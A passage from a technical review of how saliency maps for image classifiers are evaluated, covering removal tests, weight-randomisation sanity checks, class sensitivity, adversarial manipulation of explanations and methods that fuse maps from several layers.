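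ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. They repeated the comparison on *FunnyBirds*, a benchmark of artificial birds from Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) that removes whole body parts instead of pixels. Average Drop came last again, but ARCC and ROAD were statistically tied. The evidence against Average Drop, which Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues had avoided because of an earlier critique, is therefore solid, but only the test on shapes favors ARCC over ROAD.

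The shapes may favour ARCC for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. ARCC penalises broad maps, and so does cosine similarity with the shape. A map that evenly marks a region four times as large as the shape, and covers the shape completely, has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. Many of the shapes are very small, so broad maps score poorly. The correct map may also differ from the shape. A network that recognises triangles by their corners does not need the rest of the shape, and a correct map that marked only a quarter of the shape's area would also get 0.5. An uninformative background can still affect the class score too, as the BlockMNIST pattern probably did.

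The choice of maps matters more when comparing depths. Domeniconi and colleagues computed every layer-based map at the end of the shallowest stage and the other maps at the input. Their correlations therefore show which metrics can identify the better methods among maps from early in a network, but not whether ROAD or ARCC is biased when comparing a 7 × 7 map with a 56 × 56 map of the same image.

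### Comparing maps of different resolution

Removal tests are most reliable when the competing maps have the same grid and the tester uses both removal orders with the same filling. Comparing maps from ResNet-18's four 7 × 7 layers, or HiResCAM with Grad-CAM at one layer, meets these conditions, although one map may still be smoother than the other. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the filling, patches and network match.

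To compare two maps with different grids, the tester can average both over the same patches, no smaller than the cells of the coarser map, and remove whole patches. The removed regions then have the same shapes for both maps, so the result shows which map ranks regions of that size better. A pixel map can win this test fairly, but the test does not measure detail within a patch, which is usually the reason for computing a pixel map.

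Testing that detail requires small holes, and then texture matters again. A useful control would keep the total score of each coarse cell but replace the detail inside it with detail of the same texture from another image's map. If the real detail scored no better than the borrowed detail, the removal test would give no reason to trust the real detail. Without such a control, a fine map's lead over a coarse one on deletion or MuFidelity is weak evidence that it is more faithful, and so is a coarse map's lead on insertion or ROAR. A lead that goes against the metric's usual preference is stronger evidence.

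Removal tests cannot measure how much of the network a map explains, because they change the image and measure only the effect on the final output. Grad-CAM and filtered Integrated Gradients could therefore get the same insertion-minus-deletion score, even though Grad-CAM accounts for only the end of the network and Integrated Gradients accounts for all of it.

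## What happens to the maps when the model or the input is changed

To test whether a map depends on a particular layer, researchers can replace that layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map looks the same, it did not reflect what the layer had learned. They can also compute the map for a different class, or alter the photograph so slightly that the prediction stays the same. A good map should change with the weights and with the class, but not with imperceptible changes to the photograph. Deep maps are smooth and have few cells, so they may look stable in all of these tests, even when the weights or the class change and the map should too.

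### Randomising a network from the top down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a cascading test. They gave the output layer new random weights, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They then randomised the next layer down as well and repeated the comparison, continuing until no learned weights remained. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the maps with those of normally trained networks.

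Adebayo and colleagues counted the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed in both tests. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from its product with Grad-CAM did not change in the cascading test, no matter how much of the network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the measured change in the maps depended on whether the researchers kept the signs of the scores. The rank correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Much of this happens because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, every background pixel has the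 value 0, so its score is 0 whatever the gradient, and the shape of the digit appears even if the network is random.

Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. One measure Adebayo and colleagues used was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of the two methods that failed.

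### Why the comparison favours noisy maps

One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores within a patch of each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM if negative covariance is ruled out. Fresh random noise therefore does extremely well on the test, although it explains nothing. Noisy gradient maps get some of the same advantage.

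The formula also puts smooth maps at a disadvantage. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of 0, and $C$ is usually 0.0009 for maps scaled from 0 to 1. The factor is then 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, for noisy patches with variances of 0.04, and 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82, for smooth patches with variances of 0.0001. This may be why Grad-CAM ended up beside Guided Backpropagation. It may also explain a result in *Hidden Monotonicity*, which randomised the last three layers of a VGG16. Measured by SSIM, the maps from the paper's own method changed less when the method split the network at a deeper layer.

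Rank correlation has a different problem with coarse maps if researchers report its absolute value. For two unrelated maps with $n$ independent cells, the average absolute correlation is about

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The average absolute correlation between two unrelated maps is about 0.004 for maps of 50,176 pixels, but 0.12 for maps of 49 cells. It rises to 0.27 if neighbouring cells are so similar that each map has only ten effectively independent parts. A coarse map can therefore have a noticeable score even when it no longer has any relation to the original. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the criticism from Binder and colleagues, but one of its two replacements is a rank correlation, which noise can also push towards zero.

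Binder and colleagues' second objection concerns the randomisation itself. The random upper layers still receive activations from trained lower layers, and strong activations tend to dominate whatever the weights above them are. By their theorem, if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Randomising the upper layers also cannot make part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, matter if the lower layers do not respond to it.

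Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the relevance-propagation maps barely changed. Completely different maps would have been less faithful to the network's output. Even a fully random network can produce maps with some information about the image. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised ResNet-34 did slightly better in deletion tests than random noise on the same grid.

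Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients when they replaced the highest-ranked patches with blurred ones. Guided Backpropagation had ranked below all three in the randomisation test. The patch result is weaker support for Guided Backpropagation than it seems, because a map can usually do well by tracing the only object in the photograph. But the theorem about noise does not depend on this comparison, and the mathematics supports Binder and colleagues' recommendation to use the randomisation test only as a pass-or-fail check.

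### Attempts to repair the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the criticism, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the advantage that noisy maps have. They averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing it, and randomised the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods then looked much less sensitive to the weights, while Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule hardly changed.

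The gaps between methods mostly remained. The largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the largest gap. The criticism is right about the direction of the bias, but the bias was small in this experiment.

Their other version avoids comparing maps altogether. It measures the entropy of the histogram of a map's scores, $\xi$, before and after randomising the whole network, and computes the relative rise:

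$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and in some settings Grad-CAM ranked slightly below a random map. That last result is weak evidence against Grad-CAM, because a histogram records how often each score occurs but not where. If randomisation moves a blob from the dog to the sky without changing its shape, the entropy stays the same, so the measure does not detect the change even though the map is completely different.

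Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) had already found that the outcome depends on the task. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. A network trained to classify the digit in such an image may respond only weakly to the shape beside it, in which case even a method whose map doesn't depend on the class can mark the digit.

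### Randomising only the classifier

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the cascading test on 60 brain scans with five sets of random weights. For deep maps, the first step is the most informative. It randomises only the classifier head, which turns the network's features into scores for the tumour types, so the activations stay the same but the network can no longer tell the types apart. The table shows the absolute rank correlation with the original map.

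| Randomised part | Eigen-CAM | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.683 | 0.330 | 0.265 |
| Down to a middle block | 0.539 | 0.553 | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| Down to a shallow block | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.364 | 0.302 | 0.304 |

Eigen-CAM's 1.000 follows from its definition, because it displays the main pattern in the activations, which a new head does not change. LayerCAM's 0.920 is more surprising because its formula contains the gradient of the class score, although it discards the negative gradients.

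If every channel is twice as active in one cell as in another and the gradients are the same in both, LayerCAM gives the more active cell twice the score, whatever the new weights are. HiResCAM also doubles the score, but with random weights the score is as likely to be negative as positive, so the more active cell ranks lower about half the time. Like LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients when it computes its channel weights, which may explain its correlation of 0.683.

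Grad-CAM's averaged weights produce a smooth map, yet its correlation fell to 0.330, so noise cannot explain the difference between LayerCAM and Grad-CAM. The order of the methods with low correlations means much less. HiResCAM's correlation rose slightly as the randomisation went deeper, so 0.3 may be a typical correlation between unrelated maps of these scans, because every scan shows a bright head on a dark background and smooth maps have few independent cells. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues sensibly use the test to separate Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM from the rest, without ranking the others.

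They also conclude that these two maps depend largely on image structure rather than on what the network learned. The lower rows of the table suggest a narrower conclusion, that the maps seem to depend on the learned features but hardly at all on how the classifier uses them. Once the randomisation reached the middle of the network, both correlations fell to about 0.55, although the results varied considerably between sets of random weights. Such maps can still find a tumour if the features respond strongly to it, and LayerCAM had the best pointing-game accuracy of the older methods on these scans. That accuracy is poor evidence that the map explains the diagnosis, although it is good evidence that the features respond to tumours.

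### Explaining a different class

Computing the map for another class is a similar test that leaves the network intact. Rebuffi and colleagues computed maps on VGG16 for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, using the most likely and the least likely class for each photograph. For a photograph of a corgi, the least likely class was the black widow spider. They measured the rank correlation between the two maps at several layers.

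The correlation was close to 1 at every layer for Guided Backpropagation and Excitation Backprop. It was closest to 0 for the contrastive version of Excitation Backprop, and negative for Grad-CAM, input times gradient and the gradient summed over channels. Moving the cut to the last convolutional layer therefore does not make a method sensitive to class if its rule has already removed the difference between classes. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier theoretical work that found Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the image, which would explain why the class hardly affects its maps.

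A negative correlation between the maps for two classes can be correct, although Rebuffi and colleagues treat 0 as the ideal value. Suppose a channel for fur has activations of 3, 1 and 0 in three cells, and its weight is +2 for "corgi" and −1 for "spider". The signed maps are (6, 2, 0) and (−3, −1, 0), and their rank correlation of −1 correctly reflects that the network used the same fur as evidence for one class and against the other. Taking absolute values changes the maps to (6, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and the correlation to +1.

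Whether a method keeps the sign of the evidence therefore affects its sensitivity to the class and the classifier's weights more than layer depth does. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM keep the sign until they have summed the contributions of all channels. LayerCAM discards it earlier and loses most of its dependence on the classifier's weights, even at a deep layer. Similarly, relevance rules that keep only positive contributions make maps converge on one pattern.

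Rebuffi and colleagues also proposed making any method more sensitive to class by training the network one small step towards the class in question before computing the map. This weakened the correlation between the two maps for nearly all methods. But the resulting map explains a slightly altered network, so greater class sensitivity does not by itself make it more faithful to the original network.

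### Changing the image but not the answer

A map should change little when the photograph changes slightly. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested pixel-level maps from the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. As a baseline, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for each method.

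An overlap of 30% is far above the 2% expected by chance, and the measure is strict. If the scores follow a bell curve and two maps have a correlation of 0.7, their top 2% of pixels overlap by only about 31%. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and mainly disturbed small areas. A coarser map would probably average out this kind of instability.

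Their deliberate attacks changed the maps more. Over 300 small steps, they searched for a change to the image that lowered the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, shifted the map's centre of mass or moved the map to a chosen region, while keeping the predicted class the same. One attack moved the map's focus from a lorry to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, but its maps could still be changed.

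Because an image has so many pixels, an attacker's coordinated changes can have a much larger effect than random changes of the same size. Suppose a neuron adds up all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 photograph with weights of equal size, and every value changes by the same amount. If every change raises the sum, the sum moves $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as it typically would if the directions were random, because random changes mostly cancel. In a deep network, coordinated changes can switch many ReLUs on or off and so change the gradient, even if the final class score hardly moves.

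Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. For a photograph $x$ with map $h(x)$ and network output $g(x)$, they searched for a nearby image $x'$ that minimised

$$\lVert h(x') - h_{\text{target}} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, the second keeps the network's output close to the original, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. In one example, they changed a photograph of a dog so that its map looked like the map of a cat. They attacked six attribution methods on VGG-16, using 100 photographs for each, and the resulting maps closely resembled their targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. The attacks worked similarly well on ResNet-18, AlexNet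 and DenseNet-121.

They traced the problem to curvature. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of images that give the same output, so on a strongly curved surface it can turn sharply over a short distance. They proved a bound for networks that replace ReLU with softplus, a version with a rounded corner:

$$\lVert h(x') - h(x) \rVert \le \beta\, C\, d(x, x').$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance along the surface, $C$ depends on the network's weights and $\beta$ sets how sharply softplus bends. When the input moves from −0.05 to 0.05, the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of softplus with $\beta = 1$ changes by only about 0.025.

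Computing the map with softplus and a low $\beta$ restored the original explanation for all six methods, as did SmoothGrad. Both were also harder to attack directly. But the network still uses ReLU to make its prediction, and the smoothed map is more stable because it is computed from a slightly different function.

### What protects a deep map

Deep maps have two likely advantages when the image changes. Averaging over cells can remove independent noise, and fewer non-linear steps remain between the chosen layer and the class score. The second advantage is clearest at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where HiResCAM's cell scores add up to the class score apart from a constant. The gradients there depend only on the fixed weights of the final layer, so a change to the image can affect the map only through the activations. A pixel gradient passes back through every ReLU in the network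 and can change whenever one of them switches on or off. In VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, the gradients at the last convolution can also change, so the advantage is smaller.

However, this does not make a last-layer map safe from attack. The class score stays the same as long as the sum of the cell scores does, so two cells could go from 6 and 1 to 1 and 6 without affecting the prediction. An attacker can still adjust 150,528 colour values to control the 49 cells of a 7 × 7 map.

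Averaging neighbouring positions within a map offers even less protection against deliberate changes. It removes scattered noise, but if the highlighted region has been moved from a lorry to a cloud, it will still be on the cloud after averaging in 32 × 32 blocks. SmoothGrad helps because it averages maps from many nearby images, most of which do not share the manipulated gradient.

The experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues only partly support this reasoning. The maps kept their overall shape under random noise, which suggests that a coarser map would have been more stable. But neither group tested Grad-CAM or computed the same method at several layers, so their results cannot show how much depth improves stability. The results also give no reason to expect deep maps to resist a deliberate attack.

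A fair comparison would also need a measure other than the overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. On a 224 × 224 image, one cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024 pixels, so the overlap would mainly show whether the highest cell had stayed in place. For a pixel map, it would compare 1,000 separate positions. Averaging both maps over the same blocks before comparing them would avoid this problem, as would measuring how far the centre of mass has moved, which Ghorbani and colleagues found to match visible changes best.

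### When stability comes from ignoring the model

A map can be stable without having anything to do with the model's decision, so a high stability score needs a second test beside it. Eigen-CAM, for example, produces the same map for every class, and the map does not change when the classifier head is randomized. Yet it should be stable when a small change to the photograph leaves the deep activations almost unchanged.

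Removal tests by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the areas Eigen-CAM highlights often have little to do with the model's prediction. On everyday photographs, Eigen-CAM had the worst deletion score of the ten maps they compared, 0.573 against 0.341 for HiResCAM, and the worst insertion score, 0.640 against 0.854. On brain scans, it came last in deletion and second to last in insertion. These maps came from deep layers, so resolution alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

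Maps that ignore the class are not necessarily stable either. Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated relevance maps that used the class-insensitive z-plus rule in all but the first layer. Such maps still depend on the activations, which an attacker can change by altering the pixels.

An unstable map may still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the gradient accurately measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image, and that the network itself is fragile. A network might also switch between larger pieces of evidence, recognising a dog by its head in one photograph and, after a tiny change, by its paws. A faithful map should then move, even though the prediction is still "dog". Hiding the head in both photographs would help to test whether the map should have moved. If the class score falls much less in the altered photograph, the change in the map was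 correct.

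## Methods that combine layers to get fine and reliable maps

Maps from deep layers usually highlight the right region but are coarse, while maps from shallow layers are fine but noisy, so several researchers have tried combining them, which is called layer fusion. If it works, a map could be both fine and faithful, and the trade-off between resolution and faithfulness would apply only to single-layer maps.

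A sharp combined map can still mislead. Suppose someone extracts the edges of a photograph with a filter that uses no network, then multiplies them by a Grad-CAM map for "dog". The product shows a crisp dog that disappears when the class changes to "cat", but none of the fine detail comes from the network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, comes close to this because Guided Backpropagation hardly responds to the network's later weights. Each fusion method therefore raises the question of whether its fine detail is evidence from the part of the network being explained or just image structure that a deep map has let through.

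### Adding maps

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a map with one score per input cannot, in general, both account for the whole output and stay the same wherever the network acts as one fixed linear function. Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole output but lacks the second property. For example, a function could equal $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are larger. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the inputs scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking flips, although the same linear function applies at both points.

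Their solution was to give scores to the network's constant terms as well. In a ReLU network with inputs $x_i$ and constants $b_j$, the class score is exactly

$$y = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial b_j}.$$

The constants include the shifts from batch normalisation, so this sum recovers the contributions that input times gradient misses in networks like ResNet. A convolutional layer applies the same constant at every cell of a channel, so the contributions from each channel form a map.

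FullGrad turns this formula into a map by taking the absolute value of each channel's contributions, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1, enlarging them and adding everything up. The rescaling cancels out the size of the channel's constant. If a channel has a constant of 0.2 and gradients of 1, 3 and 5 in three cells, the contributions are 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1. A constant of 20 gives the same result. After these steps, the map no longer adds up to the class score or separates evidence for a class from evidence against it.

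The rescaling also gives every channel equal weight. VGG16 has 4,224 convolutional channels, and 3,072 of them have grids of 28 × 28 cells or smaller, so coarse maps dominate the sum. This may explain why FullGrad maps look cleaner than pixel-gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret report that FullGrad did better than competing methods in a pixel-removal test and in remove-and-retrain, but remove-and-retrain favours smooth maps.

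*Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds Grad-CAM maps from all convolutional layers, weighting each layer by the mean or maximum of its channel weights. It clips the largest layer weights at a percentile that the user chooses. For example, if four layers have weights of 1, 2, 3 and 50, clipping at 3 reduces the last layer's share of the total from 89% to 33%. Lowering the percentile therefore makes early layers more visible and reduces the dominance of the layers with the largest weights.

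On PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs with a DenseNet121, Winsor-CAM reached an overlap (IoU) of 46.8%, against 39.0% for Grad-CAM. It also had better scores for insertion (0.656 against 0.623) and deletion (0.197 against 0.242). But Wall and colleagues chose the best percentile for each image and each metric, using the object's outline to choose it for the overlap. They present the results as an upper bound that simulates a user tuning the map. Choosing the best setting can improve the scores by itself. If changing the percentile shifted an image's overlap by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, picking the best of 11 settings would add about 8 points on average. The effect is probably smaller in practice because real settings give similar maps, but the comparison is still unfair to Grad-CAM, which had no such choice. In a fairer comparison, with the percentile fixed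 across images, even the worst setting beat FullGrad on every metric.

In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) tested the fused version of Jiang and colleagues' LayerCAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. On VGG16, LayerCAM had an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.44, against 0.40 for Grad-CAM. Both scored 0.58 on insertion, so all of the gain came from deletion, which tends to favour fine maps. On ResNet50, the two methods tied at 0.35. Other researchers found that LayerCAM's maps barely changed when they randomised the classifier head, and adding together several maps with this insensitivity would not remove it.

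Much of this work aims to locate objects with a network that has learned only from class labels. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) argues that conventional fusion easily loses shallow features in background noise. *Region-CAM* (2025) reports a localisation accuracy of 51.7% on ImageNet, 4.5% better than LayerCAM. A map that covers the whole object is good for localisation even if the network used only part of the object, but it is then a poor explanation of what the network used.

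### Which maps are worth adding

Rebuffi and colleagues tried fusion with nine attribution methods. They weighted the layers in four ways: equally, in proportion to depth, by how well a linear classifier could recognise the class from the layer's features, and by how much the layer's average activations varied between images. They then combined the maps as either a weighted sum or a product with the weights as exponents. The table shows pointing-game accuracy for the best single layer and for the best of the eight combinations.

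| Method | ResNet50, all photographs | ResNet50, harder | VGG16, all photographs | VGG16, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 90.2 → 91.2 | 81.9 → 83.8 | 86.4 → 86.9 | 74.5 → 77.4 |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4 → 88.7 | 77.0 → 79.1 | 86.0 → 86.8 | 72.6 → 74.5 |
| NormGrad | 84.6 → 83.5 | 72.2 → 70.2 | 81.9 → 81.8 | 64.8 → 64.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 82.3 → 81.0 | 67.9 → 63.4 | 75.8 → 74.4 | 53.0 → 51.6 |
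| Grad-CAM | 90.3 → 90.5 | 82.3 → 82.6 | 86.6 → 80.6 | 74.0 → 67.8 |

Across all nine methods, the best combination of layers beat the best single layer in 13 of 36 comparisons and lost in 22. Only input times gradient and selective NormGrad improved in every comparison. Both multiply gradient and activation separately in each cell and use the sign of the product. Selective NormGrad does this by keeping only the positive products before computing their length. Ordinary NormGrad also weights each cell separately but ignores sign, and combining layers made it worse. Grad-CAM keeps the sign but averages the gradients, and it lost about six points on VGG16 with combined layers.

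Multiplying the maps with the classifier-based weights improved all four results for input times gradient, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, so the gains do not depend on picking the best of eight combinations. However, a poor choice of weights can lower results by more than fusion raises them. Weighting by the variation in activations lowered the result for input times gradient by about seven points on the harder photographs with VGG16. That variation drops in the last two layers of VGG16, which are the most useful, so this scheme gives them too little weight.

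Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran a more controlled version of this comparison. They tested two methods that simplify the gradient with a singular value decomposition. One then averages the result to a single weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does, and the other keeps a separate weight for each cell. For both methods, they used the same network, fused the same two layers, and gave each layer the same share of the sum.

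| Weights | Layers | Brain scans, pointing game | Brain scans, concentration | Photographs, pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | Deepest | 20.5% | 1.63 | 90.0% |
| One per channel | Both | 18.7% | 1.47 | 90.5% |
| One per cell | Deepest | 25.8% | 2.19 | 91.2% |
| One per cell | Both | 43.3% | 2.31 | 94.7% |

Adding a finer layer does not always improve a map. On the brain scans, fusion lowered pointing accuracy by 1.8 points with one weight per channel but raised it by 17.5 points with one weight per cell.

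Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that averaging two coarse maps gives a blurrier one, while averaging two spatially resolved maps reinforces the peak. But the finer layer has 30 × 30 cells whether the weights are per channel or per cell, so coarseness cannot be the whole reason. The fur example suggests a better explanation, which is that a shallow map with one weight per channel marks a texture or edge everywhere it occurs. If the deep map gives the tumour 0.9 and the edge of the skull 0.6, and such a shallow map gives them 0.4 and 1, the averages are 0.65 and 0.8, so fusion moves the peak to the skull. With the same deep map, a shallow map with a separate weight for each cell could give the tumour 1 and the skull 0.2, for averages of 0.95 and 0.4. In the paper's example images, the method with one weight per channel tended to mark the outer contour of the head.

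The experiment somewhat favors the method with a weight per cell, because the layers and their shares were chosen to suit it. Another choice might have hurt the other method less. The benefit is mostly a better-placed peak, since concentration rose only from 2.19 to 2.31 and the deletion score got worse.

This makes the gains of Winsor-CAM harder to interpret, because it also adds maps with one weight per channel. Its layer weights may limit the damage from poor shallow maps, but some of the gain could also come from choosing the percentile for each image and from IoU being higher for broad maps.

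### Multiplying maps

RefineCAM, from Domeniconi and colleagues, enlarges the maps from a chosen layer and from all the deeper layers under consideration, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

$$M_{\text{refined}} = M_l \times M_{l+1} \times \cdots \times M_L.$$

Multiplying maps whose scores lie between 0 and 1 works like a logical "and". A pixel that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in three maps has an average score of 0.63 but a product of 0.08. Multiplication therefore removes speckle from a shallow map wherever a deeper map has scores near 0.

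Multiplication also prevents shallow maps from restoring a region that the deep map wrongly scores as zero. Zeros are common because many methods discard negative scores. This is a particular problem for small objects, where a fine layer would help most and deep maps often peak in the wrong cell. If the maps are added instead, a shallow map may still restore the region.

Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ARCC, their score that combines pixel removal, self-consistency and compactness. The first number in the table is for the plain map at the shallowest layer they used, and the second is for the refined map.

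| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 |

Score-CAM and ShapleyCAM also use one weight per channel, which Score-CAM sets by masking the image and ShapleyCAM by an approximation from game theory. Multiplying maps from different layers improved both methods and Grad-CAM++ on all three networks, although adding maps with this kind of weight had made the results worse on the brain scans. Multiplying avoids this problem because it suppresses textures outside the deep map's bright region. LayerCAM, which already has a weight for each cell, improved less. Guided Grad-CAM became worse, perhaps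 because its maps are so sparse that multiplying them leaves almost nothing.

The comparison lacks the most important baseline, the deepest map on its own. Multiplying a noisy shallow map by a good deep one should improve the shallow map even if it contributes nothing useful to the product. The results show that a deep map reduces the noise in a shallow one, but they leave open whether the shallow detail improves on the deep map.

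The choice of metric adds to the doubt. In a smaller test on 100 photographs, multiplication scored higher on ARCC than the geometric mean for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. Domeniconi and colleagues suggest that multiplication filters noise better. But the geometric mean is a root of the product, so both maps rank the pixels in the same order and get the same result in the pixel-removal part of ARCC. The difference comes entirely from the other two parts, which depend on the size of the pixel values. Multiplication makes a map darker and more compact, which raises its ARCC score.

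### Refining a deep map step by step

Poly-CAM starts from the last layer's map and repeatedly increases its resolution. At each step, Englebert and colleagues enlarge the current map and multiply it by the next shallower map, after dividing that shallower map by its own local average:

$$P_l = \frac{M_l}{\text{local average of } M_l} \times \text{enlarged } P_{l+1}.$$

Suppose four fine cells lie under a deep cell with a score of 0.8, and the shallow map gives them scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Ignoring interpolation, dividing these scores by their average of 1 and multiplying by 0.8 gives refined scores of 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, which still average 0.8. Shallow scores of 20, 10, 10 and 0 would give the same result. The total credit for an area therefore depends on the deep map, and the shallow map affects only how that credit is divided within the area. In the published examples, maps made without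 dividing by the local average shrank to a few high-contrast details such as eyes and beaks.

Poly-CAM weights each channel by how much the class probability changes when the network is given only the parts of the image where the channel is active, and when those parts are hidden. It does not use gradients. The five layers used in VGG16 have 1,472 channels, so the version that does both tests needs almost 3,000 runs of the network per image.

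For this version, the next table compares the insertion minus deletion score of the refined map at each step with that of the plain map from the same layer.

| Block of layers | VGG16, plain | VGG16, refined | ResNet50, plain | ResNet50, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (deepest) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
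| First | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

The plain maps become much worse in layers closer to the input, while the refined maps keep their score or improve. Unlike the RefineCAM results, this comparison includes the deepest map, and the refined map beats it. On VGG16, most of the gain comes from deletion, which fell from 0.18 to 0.15, while insertion rose only from 0.60 to 0.61. On ResNet50, insertion rose from 0.65 to 0.67, which is a small gain but more convincing because insertion tends to favour coarse maps.

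On ResNet50, however, the plain map from the fourth block scored 0.39, the same as the fully refined map. Moving back one block improved the score as much as combining five layers did, even though the refined map is much finer.

*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) introduces FG-CAM. The method first computes the weighted feature maps of the last convolutional layer, for example with Grad-CAM, but does not add them up. It then uses relevance propagation with the z-plus rule to pass their scores down to a chosen layer, where it adds up the channels. Qiu and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 with batch normalisation, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs for the removal tests.

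| Test | Method | 14 × 14 cells | 28 × 28 cells | 56 × 56 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion minus deletion (higher is better) | Grad-CAM | 0.285 | 0.109 | 0.064 |
| | LayerCAM | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.429 |
| | FG-CAM with Grad-CAM | 0.506 | 0.498 | 0.494 |
| Average Drop (lower is better) | Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| | LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |
| | FG-CAM with Grad-CAM | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |

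This version of Average Drop keeps the highest-ranked half of the pixels and blurs the rest, so a map can't score well just by highlighting the whole image. FG-CAM scored best of the three methods at every resolution, and its score barely changed with layer depth.

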